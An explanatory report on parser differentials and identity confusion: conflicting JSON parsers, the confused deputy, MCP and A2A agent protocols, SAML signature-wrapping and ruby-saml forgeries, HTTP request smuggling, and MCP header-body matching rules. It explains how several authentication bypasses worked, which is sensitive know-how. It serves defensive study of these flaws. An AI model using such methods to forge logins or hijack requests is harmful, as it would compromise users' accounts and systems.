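# Parser Differentials and Identity Confusion in AI Agent Systems

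## What are parser differentials and identity confusion, and where do they arise in an AI agent system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, such as finding a flight and paying for it. The model usually relies on other software to do this. An application passes it the user's input, tool servers connect it to databases and booking systems, login services verify users' identities, gateways filter traffic, and agents run by other companies handle some tasks. Each of these is a component, a separately built part of the system that receives, interprets or forwards messages. Different teams write the components, often in different programming languages, and the system's security depends on the components agreeing about what a message means and who sent it.

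A parser differential occurs when two components interpret the same input differently. Identity confusion occurs when a component attributes a message, credential or action to the wrong party. Both faults are older than AI agents. They have allowed forged logins under SAML, a standard by which a login service confirms a user's identity to other sites, and HTTP request smuggling, in which a web request gets past a server that should have blocked it.

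### One input, two readings

A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming text or bytes into data the program can use. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) defines two parsers, p1 and p2, as disagreeing if there is an input x for which p1(x) ≠ p2(x). Its first example is the number 12345678901234567, which one parser may return as written, another may round to 12345678901234570, and a third may cut down to 4294967296.

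Möller and colleagues considered only valid inputs. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that in practice the trouble often starts with an input that both parsers accepted but should have rejected. They also extend the idea to differences that arise after parsing. An earlier technique, which Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) formalized in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, feeds the same input to two parsers and compares the structures they build. But two programs can build identical structures and then interpret them differently. For example, both may extract the date 03/04/2026 without error, but one then books for March and the other for April. So p(x) has to stand for the meaning a component acts on.

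The plainest example needs only one line of JSON, the text format in which most agent messages travel. A JSON object is a set of names paired with values. Suppose a travel request contains this one:

`{"city": "Oslo", "city": "Bergen"}`

If a JSON object gives a traveller's destination first as Oslo and then as Bergen, the result depends on the software that reads it. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), the internet standard edited by Bray (2017), recommends that names within an object be unique ("SHOULD") but does not require it. It calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many implementations report only the last pair, which gives Bergen. Others report an error, and some return every pair and leave the choice to the calling program, which may well take the first. The standard also requires parsers to accept every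 text that fits the JSON grammar, which permits repeated names.

This looseness was deliberate. Douglas Crockford, who created JSON, suggested a stricter rule on a mailing list in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), under which parsers should reject a repeated name and any parser that did not must take the last value. He thought it was too late to forbid repeated names outright. The 2017 standard includes neither part of his proposal. In October 2025, a reader raised the question again by reporting that ECMA-404, the parallel JSON standard, does not require unique names at all. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that the report was rejected a day later, so the "SHOULD" remains.

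On its own, the Oslo–Bergen object is a nuisance. A parser differential becomes a security flaw when three conditions hold together:

1. One component checks the message according to its own reading.
2. Another component acts on a different reading.
3. An attacker can influence the message.

Suppose a company pays only for trips to Oslo, and a travel request lists Oslo and then Bergen. The approval service reads the first city and approves the request, but the booking service reads the last and buys a ticket to Bergen. An employee who can shape the request can use this mismatch to get around the company's rule. If nobody hostile can alter the request, the mismatch is an ordinary bug. The approval service can prevent it by discarding the original text and forwarding only the city it read.

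JSON parsers often disagree with each other. Möller and colleagues ran 22 popular parsers against each other for 24 hours and collected 29,266 distinct inputs on which at least two differed. They found only two groups whose members always agreed, one of eight parsers and one made up of the engines inside Chrome and Firefox. Two parsers in the same programming language were no more likely to agree than two in different languages. *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, a poster from Aalto University (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026), reports "exploitable discrepancies" in 59.7% of tested parser pairs.

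However, these figures count pairs of libraries in tests, and most of the differences are small. They don't show how often a real system checks input with one library and acts on it with another that disagrees. Möller and colleagues note one real case, CVE-2017-12635, in which two readings of the same JSON let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Even a small difference can affect security. For example, the Java parser gson by default drops any entry whose value is null, and a program that finds the entry missing may fall back on a less secure default.

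### The wrong party

Discussions of identity often confuse authentication with authorization. Authentication is establishing who a principal (a person, program or organisation) is, which can be done with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization is determining what that principal may do, based on the permissions attached to it. An airline's website authenticates a traveller when she logs in, then authorizes her to change her own booking but nobody else's.

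Sometimes a parser differential directly causes identity confusion. An email should have only one sender line, but Ali and Smith cite research on messages with several, where some mail programs verified one address and displayed another to the reader. As in the earlier example of the repeated city, a field appeared more than once, but here it identified the sender instead of a destination.

But identity confusion can also occur when every component reads the message the same way and authentication works perfectly. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, in which a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let the compiler write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was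 in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write to the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every party took the file name to refer to the same file, and the operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program making the request. But it could not tell that the compiler was writing on behalf of the user, who had no right to the file. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it intended to use. He uses the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

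The obvious fixes worked poorly. If the compiler had refused certain file names, it would have needed revising whenever a new sensitive file appeared, and it would have blocked some legitimate uses. Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He came to favour capabilities, which are references that both designate a file and carry permission to use it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

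### The path of one request

Two standards carry much of the traffic between the components of an agent system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI applications call tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host (the application the user sees), a client inside the host for each connection, and a server that offers tools. The host keeps the full conversation and should give each server only what it needs. Since the 28 July 2026 version, there is no opening handshake, and each self-contained request carries the protocol version and the client's stated name. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits.

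Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents to one another. An agent publishes an agent card, a JSON document that states its name, address, skills and login methods. A client agent reads the card and sends a task, and the remote agent returns the result. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), A2A proves identity with methods from the web, namely signed tokens and OAuth, a framework for granting a program access to an account without giving it the password.

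Suppose a user types "Book a flight to Springfield and a hotel near the airport" into an assistant. The assistant books the flight through an MCP server and passes the hotel request to a travel company's agent over A2A.

| Message | What the receiver interprets | Whom the receiver must identify |
|---|---|---|
| User to application | The typed request and the login | The user |
| Application to model | Instructions, request and tool descriptions, joined in one text | The speaker behind each passage |
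| Model to application | The tool call that the model wrote | The party whose wish the call reflects |
| Application to gateway | The headers of the web request | The application, and the user it acts for |
| Gateway to tool server | The JSON body of the request | The same two parties, now at second hand |
| Application to second agent | The task, in ordinary language | The calling agent, and the user behind it |
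| Tool server or second agent to application and model | The returned text | The server or agent that produced it |

Every row describes a place where a parser differential or identity confusion can begin, though some are riskier than others. The gateway row closely matches the first two conditions for a flaw. A gateway is an intermediary that handles a message on its way to the server, and it may decide which tool calls to let through. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it can do this by reading two headers that name the method and the tool, without parsing the JSON body. The server still acts on the body. Because the headers and the body now both name the method and the tool, an MCP proposal requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers do not match it. This protection works as long as the server actually compares them.

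A tool server can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If it reaches the airline's system through a single powerful account, that system receives only the server's authority and cannot tell which user a booking is for. An application can also call the wrong server. Anbiaee and colleagues found that MCP did not require applications to verify which provider a tool belongs to, and measured how often an application that was connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong one.

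The rows that involve a model have no close precedent in older systems. A conventional parser is deterministic, so it always produces the same output for the same input. Zheng and Zhang (2026) observe in *AgentRFC* that agent protocols carry natural-language text for a language model to interpret, and that this kind of "parser" behaves probabilistically. The same model can therefore interpret the same input differently on different runs, and a test in which two components agree guarantees little about whether they will agree later. The model must also infer where each piece of text came from, because instructions, user requests and tool results all reach it as a single stream, in which role tags mark the source.

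A request to book a hotel in Springfield could mean Illinois or Massachusetts, and a human travel agent would ask which. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Springfield example, compared 18 agent protocols and found that they are good at delivering well-formed messages but offer little to ensure that both ends understand them the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does somewhat better than this finding suggests, because its July 2026 version gives a server a standard way to pause a call and ask the user for a missing detail, though the server must first detect the ambiguity. A misreading is even harder to catch when the assistant delegates the booking to another agent, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools. The assistant sees the booking that comes back but may not see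 how the other agent understood the task.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures do not prevent two programs from reading the same message differently. A signature is a short value that a signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits the message, and changing a single byte makes the check fail. A valid signature thus shows that a holder of the secret key signed these exact bytes, but it does not determine how a program interprets them. If someone signs the Oslo–Bergen object, the approval service and the booking service can both verify the signature, but one still reads Oslo and the other Bergen.

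Android once had a parser differential in how it checked app signatures. An Android app arrives as a ZIP archive, and the ZIP format allows two files with the same name. One component verified the signature and another installed the app. Ali and Smith trace the flaw to how the two components stored file names. When a name was repeated, one component replaced the earlier file with the later one, while the other returned the first it had stored. An attacker could put two files with the same name in an archive, and the phone would verify the harmless one and install the other. The same components had a second flaw, caused by a programming error in which the verifier misread large values of a length field as negative numbers. It then looked for the file's contents in the wrong place and checked different bytes from the ones the phone extracted. Refusing archives with duplicate names fixes the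 first flaw, and reading the length correctly fixes the second. The cryptography was sound, so neither fix changes it.

Access tokens have the same limits. An access token is a credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do, and many tokens are signed JSON. The signature shows which login service issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who is presenting the token, because a stolen copy also passes verification. A token with a valid signature may also have been meant for a different service, so the service receiving it has to check its audience, which is the service the issuer made it for. Only that service should accept the token.

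Since the first stable version of A2A, agent cards can also carry signatures, though Zheng and Zhang note that signing is optional. A valid signature shows that the holder of some key published exactly this card. The client agent needs another source to determine whether that key belongs to the travel company named on the card.

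## How did SAML logins come to accept forged identities?

Suppose an employee opens a travel site that her company uses, which handles logins through SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). The site sends her browser to the company's login service, which checks her password and issues an assertion, a signed statement of who she is. Her browser takes the assertion back to the site, which logs her in as the user named in it. This is called single sign-on because one login gives her access to many sites.

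The assertion travels through the user's browser, so she could rewrite it. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the site often needs only one fact from it, a username or an email address. The login service's signature should stop her from replacing her name with an administrator's, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to change the name while the signature check still passes.

### The two-stage check

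Older signature formats such as OpenPGP compute one hash over a whole document and append the signature. (A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it.) SAML uses XML Signature, which can sign just one part of an XML document. The signature can sit inside that part, around it or elsewhere.

XML also allows many spellings of the same content. For example, two documents may list the same attributes in a different order. Both sides therefore convert the text to a standard form before hashing it, a step called canonicalization. If A is the assertion, C is canonicalization and H is the hash function, the login service proceeds as follows:

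1. It computes the digest d = H(C(A)), leaving out the signature element that sits inside the assertion.
2. It writes d into an element called SignedInfo, together with the ID of the assertion.
3. It signs C(SignedInfo) with its secret key, which gives the signature value s.

The site then makes two checks. The digest check recomputes H(C(A)) and compares the result with d. The signature check uses the login service's public key to verify that s is a valid signature on C(SignedInfo). The signature therefore covers the assertion only through the digest.

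Anyone can compute the digest of an invented assertion, so the digest check is useless unless d comes from the SignedInfo that the signature covers. The site must also take the username from the same assertion that it hashed. Most SAML forgeries have violated one of these two conditions without breaking the cryptography.

### Signature wrapping

SignedInfo identifies the assertion by its ID, which doesn't specify the assertion's position in the document. An attacker can therefore move the genuine signed element elsewhere in the message and put a forged one where the application will read it. The verifying code follows the ID to the genuine element and accepts the signature, but the application code reads the forged one. *Countering Wrapping Attack on XML Signature in SOAP Message for Cloud Computing* (2013) credits McIntosh and Austel with describing this attack, known as XML signature wrapping,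 in 2005.

*On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) tested 14 SAML frameworks and services and found that 11 accepted assertions forged through wrapping. The 11 included Salesforce, an IBM security gateway and OpenSAML, the library behind the Shibboleth login system. Three of the 14 had a cruder fault and accepted assertions with no valid signature. Only Microsoft SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test. An attack on a given framework either worked every time or had a negligible chance of working.

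The attacker needed only one signed assertion, even a long-expired one, and could get it by registering as an ordinary customer of the login service. Encrypting the connection did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could start from an assertion about himself.

Somorovsky and colleagues traced the fault to the way sites split login processing between two modules. One verifies the signature and the other reads the username. In most frameworks, the first module passes only a true or false result to the second, and "true" means that something in the document has a valid signature. The second module then searches the document again for an assertion and may find a different one from the one that was signed.

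Several plausible defences failed. Three of the vulnerable frameworks required a signature over the whole message, but an attacker could put the signed message inside a new one. OpenSAML checked that the verified ID matched the ID of the assertion it used, and rejected messages with duplicate IDs, but a bug in its XML library let duplicates through in some parts of the message. The C++ version of the library then found the first element with that ID and the Java version found the last, much as JSON parsers differ in the Oslo and Bergen example. Salesforce responded to the initial report by refusing any message with more than one assertion. The researchers could not find a way around this by hand, but months later they found one with their automated tool.

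Somorovsky and colleagues proposed a fix in which the verifying module passes on only the parts of the document that it has hashed. They showed that a forger would then have to break the signature itself. SimpleSAMLphp already did something similar. It copied each assertion into a separate structure, checked that the signature covered that structure, and read the user's identity only from there.

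Frameworks rarely worked this way, partly because some applications need the rest of the message. For those applications, the researchers suggested that the verifier attach a secret random value to the signed elements and that the next module accept only elements carrying it. If the value is l bits long, an attacker's chance of success is at most the larger of 2^−l and the chance of breaking the signature. But the published SAML format doesn't allow an extra attribute, so a strict parser would reject the marked message.

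Adoption was slow. *Verification of SAML Tokens* (2014), a follow-up published two years later, found 11 of 22 implementations still open to wrapping.

### Comments inside a username

A different flaw, present in several libraries, became public in February 2018. Most canonicalization methods remove XML comments before hashing, so an attacker could add a comment to a signed assertion without invalidating the signature. If the comment was inside the username, the parser stored the text before and after it as separate pieces. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* explains that some libraries read only one of these pieces as the user's name, so the site logged the attacker in under just part of the signed name.

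Kelby Ludwig of the security company Duo discovered the flaw. According to Duo, an attacker had to be able to log in as some user but did not need the victim's password. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018) lists six affected libraries, including OneLogin's ruby-saml and python-saml, and lists Google and Microsoft login products as unaffected.

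Wrapping makes a site read the wrong assertion, whereas in the 2018 flaw the site read the right element of the right assertion but extracted text that differed from what it had hashed. Returning to the verified element is therefore not enough to make a site safe. The site should read the username from the canonical text that it hashed, where the comment is already gone. The actual repairs were narrower. Ruby-saml changed how it assembled text around comments, and Okta advised developers to strip comments on arrival or reject a username that came in more than one piece.

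### The ruby-saml case

Ruby-saml is an open-source library that adds SAML login to Ruby programs. RubyGems' *ruby-saml 1.18.1* (2025) lists about 120 million downloads. GitHub used the library until 2014, when it switched to its own code. In 2024, after bug reports about that code, it considered returning to ruby-saml. By then, ruby-saml had a history of accepting forged logins. Its release notes, collected by Ecosyste.ms, show fixes in 2016, 2018 and September 2024.

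GitHub set up a test system and invited selected researchers to attack it. One of them, known as ahacker1, and Peter Stöckli of GitHub's own security team both noticed that the signature verification routine used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. REXML is written in Ruby, while Nokogiri is a wrapper around other libraries, chiefly libxml2. GitHub guesses that the project added Nokogiri because REXML lacked canonicalization at the time.

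Each check combined something found by one parser with something found by the other:

| Check | Found by REXML | Found by Nokogiri |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The signature value | The SignedInfo element |
| Digest check | The digest | The assertion |

Both parsers searched for the first signature element in the document, but the researchers found documents in which the two parsers returned different elements. Nokogiri found a genuine SignedInfo that matched the genuine signature value, so the signature check passed. REXML took the digest from a different SignedInfo, which nobody had signed. That digest matched the forged assertion, so the digest check passed too. The site never compared the forged assertion with the digest that the login service had signed.

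The public catalogue of software flaws has two entries for this case because ahacker1 and Stöckli made the parsers diverge in different ways. According to GitHub Security Lab, CVE-2025-25291 involves the DOCTYPE, an optional declaration at the top of an XML document. CVE-2025-25292 involves namespaces, which keep names from different XML vocabularies apart. Researchers at the web security company PortSwigger had found the same weaknesses independently, as they recount in *SAML roulette*.

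To forge an assertion for any user, including an administrator, an attacker needed only one valid signature made with the key that the target organisation trusted. The signature could come from an assertion issued to an unprivileged user. Sometimes even that was unnecessary, because many login services publish signed metadata about themselves. PortSwigger used such a file to gain administrator access to GitLab, a code-hosting product built on ruby-saml, without having an account. Somorovsky and colleagues had used signed metadata against OneLogin's toolkits in 2012.

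GitHub received the first report on 4 November 2024, and work on mitigations began that day. On 12 November Stöckli found the second bypass, which made the planned mitigations useless. GitHub reported both bypasses to the library's maintainer, Sixto Martín, on 14 November, and he replied immediately. GitHub's usual 90-day deadline passed on 12 February 2025 without a release. The fixed versions, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0, came out on 12 March, 128 days after the first report, and GitLab coordinated its own update with that release.

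Removing one parser was among the first ideas for a fix, but Martín and ahacker1 set it aside because it would have broken programs already built on the library. In February ahacker1 proposed a fix that broke compatibility and, two days later, one that preserved it. The released fix preserved compatibility and kept both parsers. GitHub expected a later major version to remove one of them, but RubyGems still lists both as dependencies of version 1.18.1, the newest release as of June 2026.

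### Were two parsers the bug?

PortSwigger recommended using one library both to parse signed XML and to validate it. GitHub agreed that using two parsers is risky, but concluded that the more fundamental fault was that ruby-saml did not connect the digest to the signature. Ruby-saml had already extracted a SignedInfo element with Nokogiri before it read the digest, and it later verified the signature over that element. GitHub found that if ruby-saml had also taken the digest from that element, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. The genuine digest would not have matched the forged assertion, so the login would have failed.

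Later events mostly support GitHub. Version 1.12.4, which brought the March fix to an older release series, added checks that rejected malformed XML and any document with a DOCTYPE. In December 2025, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed how to bypass both checks. The parsers still disagreed about attributes that share a short name but belong to different namespaces, and REXML still mishandled certain reserved names, so each parser could again find a different signature. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) calls the fix in 1.12.4 incomplete but states that 1.18.0, which also kept both parsers, is not vulnerable.

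*The Fragile Lock* also described a flaw that does not depend on REXML and Nokogiri disagreeing. When libxml2 reported an error canonicalizing certain unusual documents, Nokogiri returned an empty string, and ruby-saml hashed that string as if it were the assertion. An empty string always has the same hash, so the digest check no longer depended on what the assertion contained. PortSwigger found the same weakness in php-saml and in xmlseclibs, a library that many PHP programs use to check XML signatures. The fix is to reject the login when canonicalization fails.

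SimpleSAMLphp relies on xmlseclibs. In *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025), the project warned that an attacker could fabricate a response that a site would accept, and told users to update. SimpleSAMLphp was one of the two products that had passed every test in 2012, but separating signed from unsigned assertions did not protect it once the hash covered an empty text.

Taking the digest from the right SignedInfo does not fully solve this problem either. PortSwigger points out that canonicalizing SignedInfo can produce an empty text, so an attacker who obtained a signature over an empty text could attach it to any message. A site that read the digest from the canonical text would find none and would have to refuse the login. As with comments in usernames, the site needs to read from the exact text that the signature check covered.

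Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript servers, is a cleaner test because its developers fixed the flaw without making its parsers agree. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) traces the flaw to two bugs that were harmless separately. XML documents can contain processing instructions, which are notes addressed to software. The library that verified signatures, xml-crypto, wrongly merged their contents into the surrounding text before hashing it, while xml2js, which read the username, discarded them. A user could therefore delete characters from her own username after the login service had signed it, by putting them inside a processing instruction. Where anyone could register, an attacker could choose a username that contained the victim's and remove the rest.

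Node-SAML's signature-checking function returned only true or false, as in most of the frameworks from 2012. Since version 5.1.0, Node-SAML has read assertions only from verified content. The canonicalization bug in xml-crypto remains, but Trojanowska-Korepta judges that it is no longer a security problem.

The number of parsers is therefore a poor guide to whether a SAML library is safe. Removing a second parser helps, because it leaves fewer ways for the verified text and the text in use to differ. But a site with one parser can still verify one thing and act on another. The 2018 comment flaw needed only two functions that handled comments differently, and both could belong to the same XML library. Using two parsers can be safe if everything the site acts on comes from the verified text, though it is harder to say whether two parsers can ever be shown to agree.

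### Cases from 2026

New examples kept appearing in 2026, and several closely resemble the wrapping attacks of 2012. In February, the developers of authentik, an open-source login service that can also accept logins from other services, fixed a flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-25922* (2026). Under some settings, authentik used an injected assertion instead of the signed one. A few months later, they fixed a related flaw. According to authentik's *CVE-2026-47201*, anyone with an account at the other login service could reuse a valid signed assertion to log in as a different user.

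The monitoring platform OneUptime had a similar flaw, disclosed in April. WorkOS's *SAML's rough quarter* (2026) reports that one function verified the first signature in the document with xml-crypto, while another read the email address from the first assertion with xml2js. Node-SAML had combined the same two libraries, but OneUptime's flaw didn't require them to parse the document differently, because the code never checked that the first assertion was the signed one.

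In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) described the fault in Net::SAML2, a Perl library. The library searched the whole document for the username and other identity fields and took the first match, whether or not the signature covered it. Somorovsky and colleagues had proposed more than a decade earlier that only what the verifier had hashed should be passed on, but developers were still writing code that could pass on unsigned data.

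Some recent SAML forgeries have causes other than parser differentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15981* (2026) describes a WordPress login plugin that called a signature-checking function that returns −1 on error. The plugin treated any nonzero value as success, so an error counted as a valid signature. *Signature Optional* (Kervella, 2026) describes how SolarWinds Web Help Desk accepted a forged SAML response from an attacker with no credentials. Neither case involves two readings of one document.

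Researchers have been looking harder for SAML flaws, and with better tools, so these advisories do not show that SAML code is getting worse. One of those tools, from PortSwigger, searches for discrepancies between XML parsers. Okta and WorkOS both advise developers building new systems to consider OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth that avoids XML signatures. Both companies sell login services, but their advice is technically sound, since most of the flaws described above depend on XML features that a login doesn't need.

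### Known attacks

Public records on the ruby-saml parser differentials show no confirmed attack on a real organisation. The entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, carried no notice of known exploitation as of May 2026. For the empty-text flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66568* includes a 9 December 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". The flaw had just become public, so the assessment reveals little about the months that followed. Okta told the CERT Coordination Center that it had no indication that the 2018 comment flaw had been exploited in its own systems.

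The attacks work outside a laboratory. PortSwigger reports that its researchers used the ruby-saml flaws to bypass the login of a large, unnamed commercial online service. Attackers also target SAML systems without forging assertions. WorkOS reports that in March 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Citrix NetScaler appliances acting as SAML login services, which leaked the contents of memory, including administrators' session IDs.

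A forged assertion may also leave little trace, because the site records what looks like a normal login by a real user. GitHub knew of no reliable sign that someone had exploited the ruby-saml flaws. It had found one possible indicator, which worked only in debug-like settings, but withheld it to avoid revealing too much about the attack. It advised organisations to look for SAML logins from IP addresses that did not match the user's expected location.

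## How can two servers read one request differently?

The SAML forgeries depended on a single login system reading the same message in two ways. A web request usually passes through at least two servers, often built by different companies. A front server, such as a load balancer, forwards the request to a back server, which runs the application. In HTTP request smuggling, an attacker makes the two servers disagree about where one request ends. The back server then treats part of the attacker's message as the start of the next sender's request.

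### Where one request ends

HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's main protocol that dates from the 1990s, puts nothing between one request and the next on a connection. A request has headers, which are lines that each pair a name with a value, and sometimes a body. To know where the next request starts, a server has to work out how long the body is. James Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025), counts three ways of doing this:

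- The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes.
- The Transfer-Encoding header can announce that the body comes in chunks, each with its own length.
- If neither header is present, the server assumes that there is no body.

Suppose an attacker sends a request whose body the front server reads as 100 bytes long and the back server reads as 60. The front server forwards all 100 bytes as one request. The back server takes the first 60, answers, and keeps the other 40 as the beginning of the next request. Front servers often send many users' requests down the same connection, so the next bytes to arrive may come from another user. If so, the back server joins the attacker's 40 bytes to the start of that user's request and treats the result as a single request from that user.

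The servers usually disagree because one overlooks a malformed header that the other accepts. This parser differential leads directly to identity confusion, which can affect responses too. If the back server reads one request from the front server as two, it returns an extra response, and the front server may then give each user a response meant for someone else. Kettle and three other researchers tested this on a GitLab site that stores attachments to security reports. After 27,000 requests, they received a video from another person's report.

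### Twenty years of repairs

Chaim Linhart and colleagues described request smuggling in a 2005 paper for the security company Watchfire and demonstrated it on particular combinations of web servers, caches and firewalls. In one case, the request had two Content-Length headers, and one server used the first value while the other used the last, much as JSON parsers differ in which value they use when a name is repeated.

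Kettle, who directs research at PortSwigger, revived the attack in 2019 and used it to compromise PayPal's login page twice. By 2025 he was finding it inside content delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers sit in front of their customers' websites. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, came across one such flaw at Cloudflare by accident while testing a single site, when his attack redirected people who were visiting unrelated sites, including some banks. Kettle traced the flaw to a disagreement between servers inside Cloudflare's own network. An attacker could have used it to take over more than 24 million sites, but Cloudflare fixed it within hours, before anyone did.

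A flaw at Akamai, another CDN, also affected many customers at once. The researchers who reported it to those customers collected 74 rewards totalling $221,000, although the fault was entirely Akamai's. After Kettle contacted Akamai directly, the company took another 65 days to fix the flaw fully.

These flaws survived six years of patches partly because many defences detected only known attacks. Firewalls began blocking the standard test requests, which made vulnerable sites look safe, but their servers still interpreted requests differently and a slightly different request could get through.

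Stricter parsing would remove the disagreement, but it can break old software. Kettle found many sites at risk because Amazon's load balancer overlooked malformed headers that Microsoft's web server accepted. Amazon already knew about the problem but kept the default because some very old clients send malformed requests. Customers can protect themselves by changing two settings. Ruby-saml's maintainers similarly kept two XML parsers to avoid breaking existing programs.

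Some defenders also relied on attacks being impractical. In one variant of the attack, the front server ignores the length header and the back server uses it. The back server then waits for a body while the front server waits for a response, until one of them closes the connection. Researchers widely regarded this variant as harmless, but Kettle found that some back servers respond before the body arrives, which ends the wait and makes an attack possible.

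Other flaws came from Expect, a rarely used header that lets a client send a request's headers first and hold back the body until the server signals that it will accept it. A front server that handles this exchange badly can fail to account for the body still to come. Kettle looked for attacks using Expect in 2022 and found none, but in 2025 he and his collaborators found many.

### What HTTP/2 changes

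Kettle concludes that sites should stop using HTTP/1.1 between their front and back servers. HTTP/2, its successor, is a binary protocol in which every message has a built-in length. Programmers still make mistakes when they implement it, but those mistakes are much less likely to make a server misjudge where one request ends and the next begins. Most of the flaws found in HTTP/2 software so far let an attacker overload a server, not impersonate another user.

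The benefit depends on where a site uses HTTP/2. Many front servers accept it from browsers but rewrite each request as HTTP/1.1 before forwarding it. Kettle considers this worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the front server must reconcile a fourth length with the other three. The connection between browser and front server matters less, since different users rarely share it.

In August 2025 some sites could not easily follow this advice. The server software nginx and the CDNs Akamai, CloudFront and Fastly did not yet support HTTP/2 connections to back servers. Cloudflare did, but it still used HTTP/1.1 internally. Kettle's case for abandoning HTTP/1.1 is convincing mainly because researchers have found new variants after each round of patches since 2019. The flaws he reported were all programming errors that careful programmers could have avoided, but a protocol in which so many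 small errors have severe consequences is a poor choice for a connection shared by unrelated users.

### Why MCP copies fields into headers

HTTP/2 specifies where a request ends, but two servers can still read it differently. In 2026 the designers of MCP duplicated some of the information in each request and had to write rules to keep the copies the same.

An MCP request is a JSON message in the body of a web request. To route requests by tool or region, a load balancer used to have to decrypt each one and parse the whole body. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each tenant (one customer of a shared service) to ten database queries a minute. In most cases Körbächer had seen, companies never wrote such rules for MCP because enforcing them was too expensive and fragile.

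Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2243*, a proposal to standardize headers for MCP traffic over the web, removed that obstacle. It came into force with the specification of 28 July 2026. Clients now copy these fields from the body into headers:

| Header | What it repeats | When the client sends it |
|---|---|---|
| `Mcp-Method` | The kind of request, such as a tool call | With every request |
| `Mcp-Name` | The name of a tool or prompt, or the address of a resource | When calling a tool, fetching a prompt or reading a resource |
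| `Mcp-Param-*` | A tool argument chosen by the server's developer | When calling that tool with that argument |

The proposal illustrates the third header with a tool that runs database queries in a chosen region:

1. The server's description of the tool marks the `region` argument for copying.
2. A client that wants to query the region us-west1 puts `"region": "us-west1"` in the body and adds the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`.
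3. A load balancer reads the header and sends the request to a cluster of servers in Oregon, not to one in Belgium.
4. The server in Oregon runs the query using the region given in the body.

If a client writes different regions in the two places, the load balancer follows one and the server follows the other. The Model Context Protocol proposal lists three possible harms. A malicious client could send a request to a less secure region while carrying out an operation meant for a highly secure one. It could also avoid a rate limit by naming another tenant in the header, or evade a security rule by misstating the requested operation.

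This resembles the Oslo–Bergen example, except that each component correctly reads its own copy of the information, and the danger arises because there are two copies.

### Rules for matching headers and bodies

When a server finds that a request's headers and body differ, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* specification requires it to reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a HeaderMismatch error. The server must also reject a request that lacks a required header, so a client cannot avoid the comparison by leaving the header out.

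Two programs can also disagree about whether two values match, so the specification defines how to compare them. Header names are case-insensitive, but their values are case-sensitive. Servers should compare integers as numbers, so 42 equals 42.0. Developers may mark an argument for copying only if it is a string, an integer or a boolean. Integers must lie between −2^53+1 and 2^53−1, the range that JavaScript represents exactly. The number 12345678901234567, which Möller and colleagues used to show how JSON parsers differ, is outside that range.

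Some text is unsafe to put in a header. HTTP parsers usually trim spaces from the ends of a value, and a line break could let an attacker start a new header. Clients must convert such text to Base64, an encoding that uses only a small set of plain characters, and place it between fixed markers. The server must decode it before the comparison. If an ordinary value looks like an encoded one, the client must encode it too, so that no receiver can confuse the two.

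The Model Context Protocol proposal allowed developers to copy an argument from any depth within nested data into a header. The final specification excludes items in lists and anything that the tool's description defines only under certain conditions. Each header therefore corresponds to one fixed place in the request body, and two programs cannot pick different items from the same list.

### Where the header check can fail

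Matching values in the header and body are not necessarily true, because the client writes both. A client could name another company's tenant in both places. The Model Context Protocol proposal therefore requires a separate check of tenant and region values against the logged-in user's permissions. It also notes that these values come from tool-call arguments, which a language model may have chosen.

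The load balancer chooses a destination before the server compares the two copies, and an intermediary that only forwards requests need not read the body at all. A receiving server built for an earlier version of MCP may never compare the copies.

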